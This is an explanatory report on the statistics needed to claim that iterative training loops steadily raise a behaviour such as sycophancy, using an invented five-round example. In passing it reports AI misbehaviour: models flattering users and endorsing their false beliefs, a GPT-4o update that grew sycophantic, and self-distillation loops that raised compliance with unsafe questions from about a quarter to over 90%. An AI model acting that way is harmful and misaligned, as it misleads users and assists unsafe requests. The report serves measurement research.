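# Statistical standards for claiming that a training loop steadily shifts model behaviour

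## Training loops, behaviour scores and the statistics they need

A training loop trains a language model in repeated rounds, each of which uses the previous round's model or text that model wrote. After every round, researchers score some behaviour, such as sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and affirm what they already believe. The model that enters the loop counts as round 0, so a loop of four rounds yields five scores. Even if the scores rise, five noisy scores are weak evidence that the loop makes the model steadily more sycophantic, especially if the loop ran only once.

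A run is one execution of the whole loop, from round 0 to the last round. Training involves many random choices, such as the order of the examples and the wording of sampled answers, and a number called the seed fixes them. The same recipe with a new seed gives a new run, which may produce a model that behaves differently.

### Two forms of loop

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, built loops of both common forms. In the simpler form, only text passes from round to round, and the weights (the numbers inside the model that training adjusts) return to their starting values each time. The researchers fine-tuned an initial model (trained it further on a small set of examples) so that it showed some trait, such as superstitious optimism, and had it answer prompts about everyday dilemmas. Then they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the initial model on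 those answers, had that copy answer prompts, and repeated the process. If M₀ is the initial model and D₁ the first batch of answers, then M₁ = FineTune(M₀, D₁), M₁ writes D₂, and M₂ = FineTune(M₀, D₂).

The other form is preference training that continues from the previous weights. Roe and colleagues used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt and makes the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one. The chosen answers came from the latest model and the rejected ones from M₀. Each round therefore used the latest model for both its starting weights and its chosen answers, with M₂ = DPO(M₁, pairs) and M₃ = DPO(M₂, new pairs).

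This second form is close to how developers work. In *DRIFT* (2025), a method for learning from dissatisfied users, each iteration starts from the previous checkpoint and adds newly generated preference data, with the other settings unchanged. A loop can also run without any outside signal. In *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) analysed a loop in which the reward for an answer is the log-probability that the current model assigns to it.

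Roe and colleagues found that traits mostly persisted or faded when the weights were reset each round and only text carried over, whereas continual DPO, which keeps updating the same weights, could amplify them round after round.

### Why drift across rounds matters

Some training loops arise without anyone designing them. Language models write a growing share of the web, and developers collect training text from the web, so later models learn partly from earlier ones. Companies also update deployed models using feedback from users.

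OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes one such update that went wrong. The company had released five major updates to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, in about a year. The update of 25 April 2025 added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, among other changes, and the model became noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. Each change had looked beneficial by itself and the offline tests had generally looked good, but no deployment test tracked sycophancy. Such a test would have produced about half a dozen scores, and a series that short needs careful statistics.

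There is also a theoretical reason to expect a push in one direction. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, proved that light optimization against a reward changes the sycophancy rate by approximately

β × Cov(A, r),

where r is the reward, β sets how hard training pushes towards reward, and A is 1 if an answer endorses the user's false belief and 0 if it does not. The covariance runs over the starting model's own answers. If human raters favour agreement, the learned reward may do so too, the covariance is then positive, and sycophancy goes up. For a single prompt the covariance equals p(1−p) times the gap in average reward between agreeing and correcting answers, where p is the chance that the starting model agrees. A model that almost never agrees, or almost always does, therefore moves little. The theorem is about one optimization and not a chain of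 them. Repeating the step with the same raters would plausibly raise sycophancy further, but nothing in the formula promises equal steps.

Measured results are less uniform than the theory might suggest. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, scored three open models on three benchmarks at successive stages of ordinary training. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, and the average rise in those four was 4.2 percentage points.

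Much larger shifts have occurred in the kind of loop developers hope to use for self-improvement. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) repeatedly trained models to behave without a cue as they did with a harmless one, such as the word "Excellent". On a benchmark of 440 unsafe questions, compliance rose from 26% to 94% in Phi-4 and from 31% to 97% in Qwen3, both open-weight models with 14 billion parameters.

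*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves by example that comparing each round only with the one before can miss drift. Its example uses 100 tasks and a benchmark that counts only the tasks a program solves within a time limit. The starting program solves all 100, but too slowly, so it scores 0. Each replacement solves one more task within the limit but can no longer solve one of the others at all, so the benchmark records an improvement every time. After ten replacements, the score has risen to 10, but the program can solve only 90 of the tasks, even with unlimited time.

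### What a behaviour score is

Shapira and colleagues define a model's sycophancy as how often it endorses a user's false belief, averaged over prompts in which the user signals one. A benchmark estimates that average from a finite list of prompts, usually with a second language model judging each answer.

Other benchmarks define the behaviour differently, and the choice of definition can reverse a trend. Yang and colleagues followed a small model, SmolLM3, from the end of pre-training to its final release. The rate at which it abandoned a correct answer under pushback fell from 65.9% to 42.6%, while the rate at which it mirrored opinions the user had stated rose from 71.4% to 91.7%. A claim that the model became more sycophantic therefore has to name the score it is based on.

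### An invented loop with known rates

Statistical ideas are easier to follow with an invented loop whose true behaviour is known. Suppose the loop has a round 0 and four more rounds. After each round, an experimenter gives the model 400 prompts, each containing a mistaken belief, and records the percentage of sycophantic answers. The true rate, meaning the rate over an endless supply of such prompts, rises two points per round, from 20% to 28%, which is more regular than most real trends.

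| Round | True rate | Standard error | Where 95% of measured scores would fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 2.0 points | 16.1% to 23.9% |
| 1 | 22% | 2.1 points | 17.9% to 26.1% |
| 2 | 24% | 2.1 points | 19.8% to 28.2% |
| 3 | 26% | 2.2 points | 21.7% to 30.3% |
| 4 | 28% | 2.2 points | 23.6% to 32.4% |

The standard error is how far a measured score would typically fall from the true rate if the measurement were repeated many times. A single yes-or-no answer has variance p(1−p), where p is the true rate. Averaging n independent answers divides the variance by n, and taking the square root gives the standard error in the same units as the score: √(p(1−p)/n). *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends reporting it with every yes-or-no score, using the measured score as p. At round 0, the standard error is √(0.2 × 0.8 / 400) = 0.02, or 2 percentage points.

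So the noise in one score is as large as the true change in one round. Comparing two rounds is noisier because both scores are uncertain. With fresh prompts each time, the standard error of the difference between rounds 0 and 1 is √(2.0² + 2.1²), or about 2.9 points, and roughly one time in four the measured score will fall even though the true rate rose. Testing both models on the same prompts usually reduces this noise. Using more prompts also helps, but slowly, and reducing the standard error of a score to 1 point takes 1,600 prompts.

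### P-values, false positives, power and confidence intervals

A test starts from a null hypothesis, usually that nothing changed. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis and every other assumption behind the calculation are true. Suppose the experimenter measures 20% at round 0 and 28% at round 4. The standard error of that difference is 3.0 points, so the rise is about 2.7 standard errors and the p-value is about 0.008. A measured rise from 20% to 22% between neighbouring rounds would give a p-value of about 0.49, which is unremarkable.

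A false positive is a test result that indicates a change when there was none. Researchers who call a result significant whenever the p-value is at or below 0.05 will get false positives in about 5% of the cases where nothing changed, provided the other assumptions hold.

Power is the probability that a test detects a change of a given size if the change is real. In the invented loop, comparing round 0 with round 4 has a power of about 76% at the 0.05 threshold. Comparing two neighbouring rounds has a power of only about 10%, so an experimenter who tests only step by step will usually find no significant change, even though the score rises at every step.

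If a study were repeated many times and a 95% confidence interval computed each time, 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. The interval is usually the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For the measured rise of 8 points, it runs from about 2 to 14 points. This is more informative than the p-value alone because it shows that the data are compatible with both a trivial drift and a large one.

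Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants and found persistent errors in how every group, including trained statisticians, interpreted these quantities. A common error is to treat the p-value as the probability that the null hypothesis is true.

For training loops, a more damaging misreading is to treat a p-value as a test of the null hypothesis alone. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) stress in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that it tests the whole set of assumptions behind it. The 0.008 above assumes that chance could have moved the score only through the draw of questions and answers, which is rarely true in a training loop.

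### Three sources of variation

Evaluation noise is variation in a score while the model stays the same. Part of it is prediction noise, the variation in the model's answers to the same question. The rest is question noise, the variation that comes from the choice of prompts, since another equally good set of 400 would give a somewhat different score. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), which calls question noise "data noise", shows that the two variances add up to the total variance. If the model answers each prompt once, the standard error formula √(p(1−p)/n) already covers both.

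Question noise, the uncertainty that comes from which questions were sampled, matters only if a claim extends beyond the benchmark. NIST's *New Report*, which summarises the US standards agency's 2026 guidance on benchmark statistics, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed list of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The usual standard error is appropriate for the wider population but too large for the fixed list. Claims about a model's sycophancy are nearly always about the wider population.

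Run-to-run variation comes from the seeds. Two runs of one recipe can produce models that truly differ, and asking either model more questions won't show by how much. The difference can be large enough to change the conclusion. When Roe and colleagues changed only the seeds, an amplification usually disappeared. Suppose that in the invented loop the true round-4 rate varies between runs with a standard deviation of 3 points. The standard error of the net change then grows from 3.0 to about 4.2 points, and the p-value for the same 8-point rise goes from 0.008 to about 0.06.

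Carry-over is specific to loops. Suppose round 2 happens to produce a model that is 3 points too sycophantic. If round 3 trains on that model's outputs or starts from its weights, the error can raise every later score, even though it arose by chance and not from the recipe. A loop with no tendency in either direction can therefore produce scores that rise for several rounds and look much like a trend.

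Published error bars usually cover only evaluation noise. Miller's formulas treat the questions as a random sample and the model as fixed, which is right for comparing two finished models but too narrow for judging the training recipe that made them. Exceptions include the error bars from Abdel Sadek and colleagues, which show the spread over three seeds. Cost is the main obstacle to repeating training runs. *Unifying Local Communications and Local Updates for LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports single-run results, explaining that repeating full runs is often prohibitively expensive and that single runs are common practice in pre-training. Under the checklist reproduced in that paper, authors should state which kind of variability their error bars capture, and readers of a trend claim should look for that statement before looking at the bars. With 40,000 prompts per round, the invented loop would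 have a standard error of 0.2 points, but that figure would describe a single run and leave out variation between runs.

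## Deciding what is being claimed

A researcher who writes that a training loop "steadily" raises sycophancy may mean that the last model is more sycophantic than the first, that later models tend to be more sycophantic than earlier ones, or that every round adds some sycophancy. The same five scores can be good evidence for one of these claims and almost none for another.

### Three claims in symbols

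Let μ₀, …, μ₄ be the true levels of the behaviour after rounds 0 to 4, and let Δᵢ = μᵢ − μᵢ₋₁ be the true change in round i. Let S be the number of pairs of rounds in which the later round has the higher true level, minus the number in which it has the lower one. The hypotheses below are for a rise; for a fall, the inequalities reverse.

| Claim | Null hypothesis | Alternative hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
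| Net change | μ₄ ≤ μ₀ | μ₄ > μ₀ |
| Ordered trend | μ₀ = μ₁ = μ₂ = μ₃ = μ₄ | S > 0 |
| Increase at every round | Δᵢ ≤ 0 for at least one i | Δᵢ > 0 for every i |

A net change can occur without an ordered trend. Suppose the true levels of the behaviour are 20%, 32%, 28%, 25% and 22%. The last level is higher than the first, but six of the ten pairs are decreases, because the behaviour jumped once and then faded. A series can also have an ordered trend without increasing at every round. Romano and Wolf (2013), in *Testing for monotonicity in expected asset returns*, give the series 1.0, 1.5, 1.1, 1.4, 1.6, in which eight of the ten pairs are increases even though the second step is a decrease.

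An increase at every round implies both an ordered trend and a net increase, but an ordered trend does not imply a net increase. With levels of 21%, 22%, 24%, 26% and 20%, the later level is higher in six of the ten pairs, yet the last model is below the first.

The hypotheses for an ordered trend also don't cover every case, since a series can be neither flat nor rising on balance. Rank tests, which a later section covers, still usually start from the flat null. None of the three claims is about causes. Biologists distinguish a trend, which may be an accident of history, from a directed trend, which something drives. This report later applies that distinction to training loops.

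For a claim about one run, μᵢ is the true level of the model that the run produced at round i, while for a claim about the recipe, it is the average of that level over all the runs that new seeds could give.

### Testing an increase at every round

The natural way to show that every round adds something is to test each one. For each round, zᵢ is the observed change divided by its standard error, and the data support a claim of an increase at every round only if all four values exceed 1.645, the usual cutoff for a one-sided test at the 0.05 level. Statisticians call this an intersection-union test, because the alternative hypothesis is an intersection (every Δᵢ is positive) and the null is a union (at least one is not). Saikali and Berger (1998), in *More Powerful Tests for the Sign Testing Problem*, trace the method to papers by Gleser in 1973 and Berger in 1982.

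The four tests at the 0.05 level don't need the usual correction for multiple testing, because the claim requires all four to pass. If the claim is false, at least one round has a true change of zero or less, and the test for that round passes at most 5% of the time. All four tests cannot pass more often than that one does, so the probability of a false claim is at most 5%. This holds for any number of rounds, even when the steps are correlated, as they are here because neighbouring steps share a score.

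Drug regulation has the same structure. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA)'s 2022 guidance *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* describes trials of migraine treatments that must improve both pain and the patient's most bothersome other symptom. The guidance calls for no correction for multiple tests, since a trial succeeds only if both tests do. Requiring both to succeed reduces power. If two independent tests each have 80% power, both succeed only 64% of the time. Some statisticians have suggested loosening the threshold for each test to compensate, which the FDA calls "not acceptable".

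Niehaus, Viviano and Wüthrich (2022), in *Comment on "Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials"*, think the rule can be too strict. If a drug does nothing for either of two independent endpoints, the chance that both tests pass at the 0.025 level is 0.025², or about 1 in 1,600. A threshold of √0.025 for each test, about 0.158, would raise the overall false positive rate to 2.5%. But that rate holds only if the drug has neither effect. If the drug strongly relieves pain and does nothing for the other symptom, the looser rule approves it about 16% of the time. This is the case to worry about with training loops, because a behaviour can shift a lot in the first rounds and then stop.

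The simple rule is the most powerful of all monotone tests, those in which stronger evidence on any step can never turn a pass into a failure. Saikali and Berger construct more powerful tests at the same error rate by giving up that property. For two independent steps, one of their tests supports the claim when the p-values are 0.07 and 0.08 but not when they are 0.04 and 0.07, so a researcher could lose the claim because the evidence for one step was stronger. *Uniformly More Powerful, One-Sided Tests for Hypotheses About Linear Inequalities* (Liu and Berger, 1993) extends the idea to correlated estimates. Such a result would be hard to defend to a reader, so the simple rule remains the sensible default.

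### A test on the smallest step

Finance has a close relative of the problem. Many theories predict that average returns rise along some ordering of assets, and researchers used to check this by comparing the top group with the bottom one. Patton and Timmermann (2010), in *Monotonicity in asset returns*, proposed a test that uses every group. Its statistic is the smallest observed step,

J = min(Δ̂₁, …, Δ̂_N),

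where N is the number of steps and Δ̂ᵢ is the observed value of Δᵢ. If the smallest true step is positive, all of them are.

The distribution of a smallest value depends on how the steps correlate, so Patton and Timmermann estimate it with a bootstrap, a method that treats the data as a stand-in for the population and resamples from it:

1. Draw a new dataset of the same size, with replacement, from the original months. Use the same months for every group, which preserves the correlations between groups.
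2. Compute the steps in the new dataset and subtract the steps observed in the real data. This makes the resampled world flat on average.
3. Record the smallest of these recentred steps.
4. Repeat many times (they used 1,000 draws). The p-value is the share of draws in which the smallest recentred step exceeds J.

In practice, the test also divides each step by its standard error so that one noisy step does not dominate. If the model answers the same prompts in every round of a training loop, prompts could replace months, but the p-value would then account only for evaluation noise.

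Patton and Timmermann's simulations show why comparing the top and bottom groups cannot support a claim about every step. In one set of simulations, the true returns of ten groups rose overall but fell at every second step. With the largest step size, the top-versus-bottom comparison was significant in 77% of simulations and the smallest-step test in none. When every true step was positive and equal, the top-versus-bottom comparison was the better test. At a moderate step size, it detected the rise in 80% of simulations, against 48% for the smallest-step test.

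The two methods also disagreed on real data. Patton and Timmermann sorted stocks into ten groups by their past sensitivity to the market. A standard theory predicts that more sensitive stocks have higher returns. The top group's average return exceeded the bottom group's by only 0.34 standard errors, but the smallest-step test gave a p-value of 0.04 in favour of a strictly increasing relation. Average returns visibly fell between some neighbouring groups.

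### Romano and Wolf's objection

Patton and Timmermann's test can find an increase at every step even when some of the observed steps go down. Romano and Wolf traced this to the null hypothesis. The null is "no step is positive" and the alternative is "every step is positive", so a series with some rises and some falls, or with rises and one flat step, fits neither. The test therefore assumes that the relation is monotone and only determines its direction. If the assumption is wrong, the test can falsely find a strict rise with high probability.

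The worst case is a series in which one step is flat and all the others are large. The large steps pass automatically, so the series passes whenever the flat step does. The cutoff is far too low to guard against this because it was calculated by assuming that all the steps are flat and must all pass by luck. For N independent steps tested at an overall level of α, the false positive rate reaches α^(1/N), which is 47% for four steps at the 0.05 level.

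The problem is worse in a training loop, because a score that is high by luck makes the step before it look larger and the step after it look smaller. If the true level never changes and the five scores are independent and equally noisy, all four observed steps go up only once in 120 times. A test that passes 5% of such loops must therefore accept some in which a score drops. If each score has a standard error of 2 points, the test passes loops whose smallest step is above about −0.8 points. A loop with three large rises and one round of no true change would then pass about 61% of the time.

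Romano and Wolf's remedy is to put every mixed series into the null, where the intersection-union test already has it. They examined three ways of setting the cutoff for the smallest z:

- The conservative test assumes the worst case, in which a single flat step decides the outcome. In large samples its cutoff is simply 1.645 at the 0.05 level, which makes it the rule that every step must be significant by itself.
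- The two-step test first puts upper confidence limits on the true steps, then derives the cutoff from those limits at a slightly stricter level.
- The constrained-estimate test takes the observed steps as if they were true, sets one of them to zero and derives the cutoff from that.

Romano and Wolf compared these tests with Patton and Timmermann's in simulations with ten steps and 120 observations. With nine equal rises and one flat step, Patton and Timmermann's test falsely indicated a strict rise in up to about 70% of simulations when the steps were independent. Even with five rises followed by five small falls, it did so in up to 15%. The false-positive rates of the conservative and two-step tests never exceeded 5%, but that of the constrained-estimate test sometimes did. Romano and Wolf recommend the conservative test for general use because it is the easiest to carry out.

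They still prefer Patton and Timmermann's more powerful test when the relation must be monotone and only its direction is in doubt. A training loop rarely guarantees a monotone relation, because a behaviour can jump and then fade, or level off once nearly all the answers show it.

An older approach, due to Wolak, instead makes the monotone relation the null hypothesis. Researchers use the same logic informally when they argue that a rise was steady because none of the dips was significant. This argument is easier to make with noisy data, because real dips are less likely to be significant. Romano and Wolf point out that failing to reject a hypothesis never gives quantifiable evidence for it.

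### What five scores can support

The invented loop from the introduction illustrates the differences in power. Its true rate rises by 2 points every round, so all three claims are true. We assume that each round uses fresh prompts and that evaluation noise is the only source of error, and we round each score's standard error to 2 points. The difference between any two scores then has a standard error of 2.83 points.

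| Claim | What the researcher tests | True effect in standard errors | Power (one-sided, 0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net change | Round 4 minus round 0 | 2.83 | 88% |
| Ordered trend | Slope of a line through all five scores | 3.16 | 94% |
| Increase in one given round | One step | 0.71 | 17% |
| Increase at every round | All four steps | 0.71 for each | Below 0.01% |

(The 76% given for the net change in the introduction is lower because it came from a two-sided test and unrounded standard errors.) The slope does slightly better than the net change because it also uses the scores in between, but this advantage depends on the rise being nearly linear.

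The figure for the increase at every round is so low because an observed step must be at least 1.645 × 2.83, or about 4.7 points, to be significant. Four such steps add up to 18.6 points, but the true rise is 8. For all four steps to be significant, the experimenter would have to overestimate the total by more than ten points, with the excess spread evenly across the rounds.

Looking at the plot instead of testing doesn't establish the claim. Each observed step goes up only 76% of the time, so if the steps were independent, all four would go up 0.76⁴ of the time, or about one time in three. Neighbouring steps share a score, which lowers the true figure to about one in four. A perfectly steady rise measured this way will therefore usually show a dip, so a dip is poor evidence against a steady rise. Four observed rises are also weak evidence for the strict claim, since a loop with three large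 effects and one truly flat round would produce them half the time.

Detecting the net change with 80% power takes about 310 prompts per round. The strict claim needs about 8,700 per round to guarantee the same power for all four steps together. Larger effects need fewer prompts. If the 68-point rise that Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured in Phi-4 were spread evenly over four rounds, each step would be 17 points, or nearly five standard errors even with 400 prompts.

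Testing fewer, wider steps is a less demanding option. In Romano and Wolf's simulations, replacing ten steps with five that were twice as large raised the power of the conservative test from just under 5% to almost 100%. In the invented loop, scoring only rounds 0, 2 and 4 would raise power from almost zero to about 9%, which is still far too low. The claim would also be limited to a rise over each half of the loop.

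A short loop with modest effects can support a claim of net change, and perhaps of an ordered trend, in the run that produced the scores. For example, it is defensible to write that "sycophancy rose by 8 points between round 0 and round 4", but not that it "rose steadily" if readers will take that to mean it rose in every round.

### Fixing the claim before seeing the scores

All of these error rates assume that the researcher chose the claim and the rounds without looking at the data. Someone who sees a dip at round 3 and retreats from claiming an increase at every round to claiming an ordered trend, or from there to a net change, has had several chances to find an effect. Romano and Wolf warn that N must never depend on the data used in the test, which rules out dropping an awkward round or merging two rounds after seeing their scores. If the researcher weakens the claim to "at least one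 round raised sycophancy", any of the four steps could satisfy it by luck, so the tests do need a correction to control false positives.

A one-sided test at the 0.05 level has a 5% false positive rate only if the researcher chose the direction before seeing the scores. Choosing it to match the scores doubles the rate to 10%. The FDA usually uses a level of 0.05 for two-sided tests and 0.025 for one-sided tests, so the chance of falsely finding a benefit is 2.5% in both cases. Moving from a one-sided level of 0.05 to 0.025 lowers the power to detect the net change in the invented loop from 88% to 81%.

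The last thing to settle is how large a change has to be to matter. With enough prompts, even a trivial drift can be statistically significant in a test against zero. The FDA's guidance allows for a null hypothesis that includes the smallest meaningful effect. For a loop, this would be μ₄ − μ₀ ≤ δ, with δ chosen beforehand, ideally in a pre-registered plan. Suppose the invented loop shows its 8-point rise. With δ set at 3 points, the rise exceeds δ by (8 − 3)/2.83, or 1.77 standard errors, and the p-value is about 0.04. With δ at 5 points, the p-value is about 0.14. The same scores support a rise of more than 3 points but not a rise of more than 5, so a researcher who chooses δ afterwards can pick a value that passes.

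## Measuring the noise in a single score

Once the claim is specified, each round's score needs an error bar. The formula √(p(1−p)/n) gives a good one if the model answers each prompt once, the prompts are unrelated, there are plenty of them and the judge makes no mistakes. Few sycophancy evaluations meet all these conditions, so the methods below relax them one at a time. These methods cover only the noise in evaluating a trained model. Measuring variation between training seeds requires running the whole loop several times.

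### Splitting evaluation noise in two

Let A be 1 if an answer is sycophantic and 0 if it is not. Its value depends on the prompt x and on the randomness ε in sampling the answer. The law of total variance splits its variance into two parts:

Var(A) = Varₓ(E_ε[A]) + Eₓ(Var_ε[A])

E_ε[A] is the model's chance of giving a sycophantic answer to prompt x. The first term, the question variance, is the variance of that chance across prompts. The second term is the prediction variance.

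Two models with the same score can have different kinds of noise. If a model always flatters on 20% of prompts and never on the rest, it has only question noise. If it instead has a 20% chance of flattering on every prompt, it has only prediction noise. The total variance is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 in both cases. Real benchmarks show less extreme differences. NIST describes two reasoning tasks on which a group of models averaged about 83%. On word problems about small tables, the models answered each question more consistently than on logic problems, but their performance varied more between questions.

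One answer per prompt cannot separate the two kinds of noise, but repeated answers can:

1. Give the model each of N prompts K times, and score every answer.
2. For each prompt i, compute p̂ᵢ, the share of its K answers that are sycophantic.
3. Estimate the prediction variance by averaging K/(K−1) × p̂ᵢ(1−p̂ᵢ) over all prompts.
4. Estimate the question variance by taking the variance of p̂ᵢ across prompts and subtracting the prediction variance divided by K.
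5. Compute the standard error of the score, √((question variance + prediction variance/K) / N).

The subtraction in step 4 is needed because p̂ᵢ varies between prompts partly by chance. With few answers per prompt, this chance variation inflates the estimate of how much prompts really differ, and adding prompts does not remove the bias. Sida Wang's *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* tested this on a mathematics benchmark with five answers per question and found that the uncorrected estimate of the question variance between two models was off by about 70%, even with 2,000 questions.

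Suppose the experimenter in the invented loop collects five answers to each of the 400 prompts at round 0. The prediction variance is 0.08, and the prompt averages have a variance of 0.096. The question variance is then 0.096 − 0.08/5 = 0.08, so the two sources contribute equally to the variance when each prompt gets a single answer. With five answers per prompt, the standard error is √(0.096/400), or about 1.5 points, compared with 2.0 for a single answer.

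A common shortcut is to run the whole evaluation several times and take the standard deviation of the scores. This measures only prediction noise, and does so imprecisely. In Wang's simulation with 100 questions and five runs, the shortcut's estimate had about 500 times the variance of an estimate from the question-level results.

### What repeated answers can and cannot buy

Repeating answers reduces only prediction noise. Miller considers a case where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. A second answer per question cuts the total variance by a third, four answers cut it by half, and no number of answers can cut it by more than two-thirds. In the invented loop, repeated answers can cut the variance by at most half, which would leave a standard error of 1.4 points. New prompts reduce both kinds of noise, so they are the better choice when they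 cost no more than extra answers.

Treating repeated answers as if they came from separate prompts makes the error bar too small. With 400 prompts and five answers each, the simple formula with n = 2,000 gives an error bar of 0.9 points instead of 1.5.

If a single word reveals the behaviour, as in a multiple-choice test, the researcher can read the model's probability for that word directly. This removes prediction noise without resampling. It does not work for free-form answers or for models that reason before they answer.

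Miller advises against lowering the sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are, to reduce noise. Doing so changes the behaviour under study and can turn prediction noise into question noise, which resampling can't remove. It could also make a gradual trend look like a sudden jump. Suppose a model chooses between agreeing and disagreeing with a single word, and its chance of agreeing on each prompt rises from 30% to 45% and then to 55%. At temperature zero it always gives the more likely answer, so its score would be 0%, 0% and 100%.

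### Related prompts

Benchmark builders often write several prompts about the same false belief, or translate one prompt into many languages. Answers to related prompts tend to agree, so each additional prompt provides less information than an unrelated one would. The remedy is a clustered standard error, which adds a term for this agreement:

SE_clustered = √(SE² + (1/n²) Σ_c Σᵢ Σ_{j≠i} (s_{ic} − s̄)(s_{jc} − s̄))

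Here SE is the ordinary standard error, s_{ic} is the score on prompt i in cluster c, and s̄ is the average score. If two scores in a cluster tend to fall on the same side of the average, the product of their deviations from it tends to be positive, which increases the standard error.

Correcting for clustering can make the standard error much larger. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems in ten languages, but only 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test.

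For clusters of equal size m, the variance grows by a factor of about 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where ρ is the correlation between scores in the same cluster. If the 400 prompts in the invented loop were ten phrasings each of 40 false beliefs, with a correlation of 0.3, the variance would grow 3.7-fold. The standard error would rise from 2.0 to about 3.8 points, as if the benchmark had only 108 unrelated prompts.

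Sometimes nobody has recorded which prompts belong together. In *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, Llewellyn and Gray group prompts by the similarity of their embeddings (numerical representations of their meaning) and estimate the scores and groups in one statistical model.

### Comparing rounds on the same prompts

A trend claim depends on differences between scores, and those are easier to measure if every round uses the same prompts. Some prompts invite flattery from almost any model. If both rounds include them, they raise both scores and largely cancel in the difference. The researcher takes the difference dᵢ on each prompt and computes the standard error of the average difference:

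SE_paired = √(Var(d) / N) = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 SE_A SE_B r)

A and B are the two rounds, and r is the correlation between their scores across prompts. When the prompts are related, the clustered formula applies to the differences instead of the scores.

In the invented loop, a correlation of 0.5 would reduce the standard error of the difference between rounds 0 and 1 from 2.9 to about 2.05 points, and raise the power to detect the 2-point rise from 10% to 16%. It would also raise the power to detect the net change between rounds 0 and 4 from 76% to 96%. Training may weaken the correlation as the model moves further from its starting point, so the experimenter should estimate the correlation separately for each pair of rounds.

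With one yes-or-no answer per prompt, only prompts whose answers change affect the difference between two scores. Suppose that between two rounds, 37 of 400 prompts switch from an honest to a sycophantic answer and 29 switch back. The sycophancy score rises by 8/400, or 2 percentage points. If each switch were equally likely to go either way, the net number of switches would have a standard deviation of √66, or about 8.1, so the rise is only about one standard error. A plot of the scores would show the 2-point rise but not the 66 switches.

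Wang applied paired comparisons to more than 100,000 pairs of models on many benchmarks and found a simple rule for one answer per question:

SE_paired ≈ √(p(1−p) / N)

When two models answer the same questions, the standard error of the difference between their scores is roughly that of a single score. This rule follows if models of similar ability have the same chance of success on each question and those chances cluster near 0 and 1 in a particular way. Half of each model's variance then comes from the choice of questions and cancels in the difference. The remaining halves add up to p(1−p), the per-question variance of a single model with accuracy p. Readers can use the rule to judge a published difference without the question-level data.

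Combining pairing with repeated answers helps much more than either alone. Wang illustrates this for models that solve about half of the 164 problems in HumanEval, a coding benchmark.

| Comparison | Standard error of the difference | Difference needed for p < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Different questions, one answer each | 6 points | 11 points |
| Different questions, many answers averaged | 4 points | 8 points |
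| Same questions, one answer each | 4 points | 8 points |
| Same questions, many answers averaged | 1 to 2 points | 2 to 4 points |

The last column is a significance threshold, and a true difference of exactly that size would pass it only about half the time.

Sampling several answers per prompt works so well in a paired comparison because pairing usually leaves more prediction noise than question noise. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, the standard error from questions was typically less than half that from predictions. If the same held in the invented loop, ten answers per prompt would reduce the standard error of the difference between neighbouring rounds to about 1.1 points and raise the power to detect a 2-point step to about 45%.

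The pattern has exceptions. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, prediction noise was larger than question noise at a temperature of 0.8 but smaller at 0.2. Wang's data come only from tests with right and wrong answers, so the pattern may not carry over to sycophancy. A researcher can check whether it does by sampling a few answers to each prompt.

### Why a smooth curve can mislead

Researchers often judge noise by eye from the wobble in a training curve, a plot of scores against training steps. A ten-point rise seems safe if the curve wobbles by only a point or two. Wang points out that this method omits question noise, because every point on the curve uses the same questions. The luck of which questions were drawn affects the whole curve and never appears as a wobble.

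If two models answer 100 true-or-false questions without any randomness, and one gets 50 right and the other 52, repeating the test will give exactly the same scores. But on another 100 questions of the same kind, each score would typically differ by about five, so the two-question lead is little evidence that one model is better.

The visual method works when prediction noise dominates, because the wobble in the curve then contains most of the noise. Wang gives an example from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems. Training procedures A and B started from the same checkpoint (a saved copy of the model), and B scored higher throughout the curve. When the scores were treated as if they came from different questions, the difference was indistinguishable from noise. Comparing the procedures question by question gave B a lead of 1.7 standard errors, and also averaging each question's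 results over five consecutive checkpoints raised the lead to 3.5.

The gain is close to what the noise measurements predict. In these runs, the standard error from questions was about a sixth of that from predictions, so averaging five results should reduce the total standard error by a factor of about 2.1, which raises 1.7 to 3.6.

Averaging checkpoints suits a comparison of two procedures at the same stage of training, but it can mislead when the question is how the score changes over time. If the true levels over five rounds are 20%, 20%, 28%, 28% and 28%, the score jumps once, but the averages of three neighbouring rounds are 22.7%, 25.3% and 28%, which look like a steady rise. Neighbouring averages also share two of their three scores, so even pure noise produces a smoother curve than the raw scores would. Averaging repeated answers from the same round's model is a better way to reduce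 noise in a trend.

### Small evaluations

The usual 95% interval relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent results is approximately normal. On small tests this approximation is poor, and the interval makes researchers overconfident. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated tests of 3 to 100 questions for models whose true accuracy ranged anywhere from 0 to 100%. With 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they did so even less often.

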